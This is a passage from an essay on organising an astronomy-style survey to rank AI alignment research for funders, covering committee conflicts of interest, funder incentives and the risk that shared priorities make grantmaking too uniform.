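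The most workable arrangement is probably for a group of philanthropies and governments to pay for an international committee and contract out its administration. The Academies could administer it if they had enough staff. The committee would have less prestige in Washington than one appointed by the Academies, but most of the money it would try to influence is private.

### Experts with something to gain

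Astronomers have always ranked telescopes they hope to use. A survey's outcome can affect their careers but is unlikely to make them rich. Many alignment experts work for AI companies, and some own shares. Research on testing models could delay their employer's next product, while research on monitoring agents could make that product easier to sell. A company researcher could therefore undervalue research on testing without being dishonest.

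For studies that US agencies commission, the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires the Academies to make their best efforts to keep people with relevant conflicts of interest off the committee. They can make an exception if they decide a conflict is unavoidable and disclose it promptly and publicly. The committee must also be fairly balanced. The Academies define a conflict as an interest, usually financial, that could influence the committee's work or be affected by it, and they don't count a strong opinion alone as a conflict.

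Under this test, an academic who thinks debate is hopeless could serve, as long as other members balanced that view. An Anthropic employee with shares in the company would probably be excluded from ranking research on whether its models are safe to release, unless the Academies decided they needed someone in that position. Working for a technology company isn't disqualifying in itself, since the 2025 committee included members from IBM and Microsoft. The Act wouldn't cover a study with only private sponsors, so they should ask for the same rules in the contract.

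People outside AI companies can have conflicts of interest too. AISI lists seven expert advisers who guide the Alignment Project's direction, and only one of them, a visiting scientist, is at an AI company. Another is Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the first grants. This doesn't show that he influenced the award, since AISI used expert reviewers and a moderation board. The other advisers work for universities or, in one case, for the non-profit Redwood Research, all of which might apply for alignment grants. A rule that excluded everyone whose employer might benefit, and not just company staff, would probably remove all seven advisers.

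Coefficient's size creates a similar problem. Researchers who depend on its grants might hesitate to give a low rating to an area it favours, especially if it also paid for the survey. Irving would be an obvious candidate for a survey committee because he led the AISI team behind the Alignment Project. But his new organisation will use Coefficient's money to pursue a particular set of theoretical agendas, so he would be rating both his own programme and his funder's judgment.

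A survey that excluded company researchers would also lose a lot of knowledge. OpenAI told Business Today that the leading developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and large-scale computing. These developers probably also know which methods have failed on models that nobody outside their companies has used. Without that knowledge, a committee could recommend spending £10 million on an idea that a company had already abandoned without saying so publicly.

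Resolution's founders admit that joining an AI company would have given them better access to models and a view of how developers train them. They chose independence partly because they might find that alignment is very difficult, and they could say so more loudly from outside. They also think that most safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets". They are raising money to pursue different bets, so they have an interest in saying this. But if they are even partly right, a committee full of company researchers would know a great deal about a few agendas and might underrate the rest.

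Company researchers could instead serve on the specialist panels and give evidence in public, while people without shares in AI companies decided the final ranking. Astronomy surveys already separate these roles, though not for this reason. This arrangement would work only if the committee recorded who contributed what.

The Academies' disputed climate chapter shows how such a rule can fail. In *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, the critic Roger Pielke Jr. uses emails released by congressional investigators to describe what happened. He writes that the Academies first invited a lawyer whose firm represents cities suing fossil fuel companies to write the chapter. The Federal Judicial Center, the joint publisher, removed the lawyer because of a possible conflict of interest, but he continued to help with the drafting. Pielke is a partisan in this dispute, but readers could have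 judged the chapter better if it had named the lawyer as a contributor and stated his interest. Readers of an alignment survey could likewise judge its ranking better if it disclosed the name and interest of any AI company researcher who commented on a draft.

### Why would a funder follow the list?

NASA is legally required to consider its decadal surveys, but a foundation would be free to ignore an alignment survey. Astronomers also support their surveys because a united field gets more money from Congress. That incentive is weaker in alignment, where the philanthropies have already set aside large sums and expect more. Resolution anticipates an "enormous influx" of money from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's planned IPO.

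Money may not be the main constraint. Resolution identifies a shortage of experienced researchers to found new teams as one of the things now limiting funding. A funder in this situation has less use for a list of what to cut than for a survey of which agendas lack a capable team and which of those a newcomer could join after a year's training.

Speed is another obstacle. Coefficient confirmed the $160 million six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution. It could have made more than a dozen such decisions, one after another, in the time astronomers take to produce a survey. It won't wait for a committee, so a committee that wanted to affect its decisions would have to publish its conclusions in stages.

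The Alignment Project offers some evidence that funders will accept a common selection process. New backers joined after its launch, and Business Today quotes OpenAI as saying that its contribution "does not create a new program or selection process" or influence the existing one. The backers presumably accepted AISI's choices because AISI was already doing the work and each backer risked only a modest sum. OpenAI's £5.6 million is a small amount to pay to support research that it doesn't have to organise.

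A survey's sponsors could make a similarly limited commitment before they saw its recommendations. Each might promise to spend a fifth of its alignment budget on them and to explain publicly if it spent less. For Coefficient's technical team, a fifth of the 2025 figure would be $30 million, nearly as much as the whole Alignment Project. Sponsors would be more likely to keep the promise if they helped write the statement of task, as NASA and the NSF do, because the committee would then be answering questions the sponsors needed to settle.

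Some funders could not follow the same list closely. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Jaan Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, and Macroscopic supports work on the welfare of AI systems. A ranking of technical alignment research would barely cover either. These funders could still help pay for a shared facility without adopting the rest of the survey.

### Would funders become too alike?

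At present, a researcher whom Schmidt turns down can try Longview or Manifund. A shared list could close off those alternatives. Suppose five funders consider an unusual but excellent proposal, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of supporting it. The chance that at least one supports it is 67 per cent. If all five follow the same list, and the committee is no better a judge than they are, the chance falls to 20 per cent.

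Independent funding decisions also make harmful research more likely to be funded. If each of five funders independently has a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly supporting a harmful project, the chance that at least one supports it is 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if they all follow a single list. Funders who worry about dangerous research therefore have a reason to share warnings even if they set their priorities separately.

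Real alignment funders are less independent than the ones in these figures. Coefficient funds some of the smaller grantmakers. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's selection process and gets money from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors. Many funders probably also consult the same experts. A committee that included people outside this circle could give funders an opinion they don't currently hear, and so make their decisions more varied.

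The risk of uniformity would be greatest if Coefficient spent its whole budget according to a survey, because nobody else could make up for a mistake of that size. If it spent a fifth of its money that way and left the rest to its own grantmakers, a researcher neglected by the survey would still have somewhere to apply. Smaller funders could then use the survey to look for promising work that it had ranked low. They would need to know what Coefficient was already funding, but the digest's compiler could count only its public grants.
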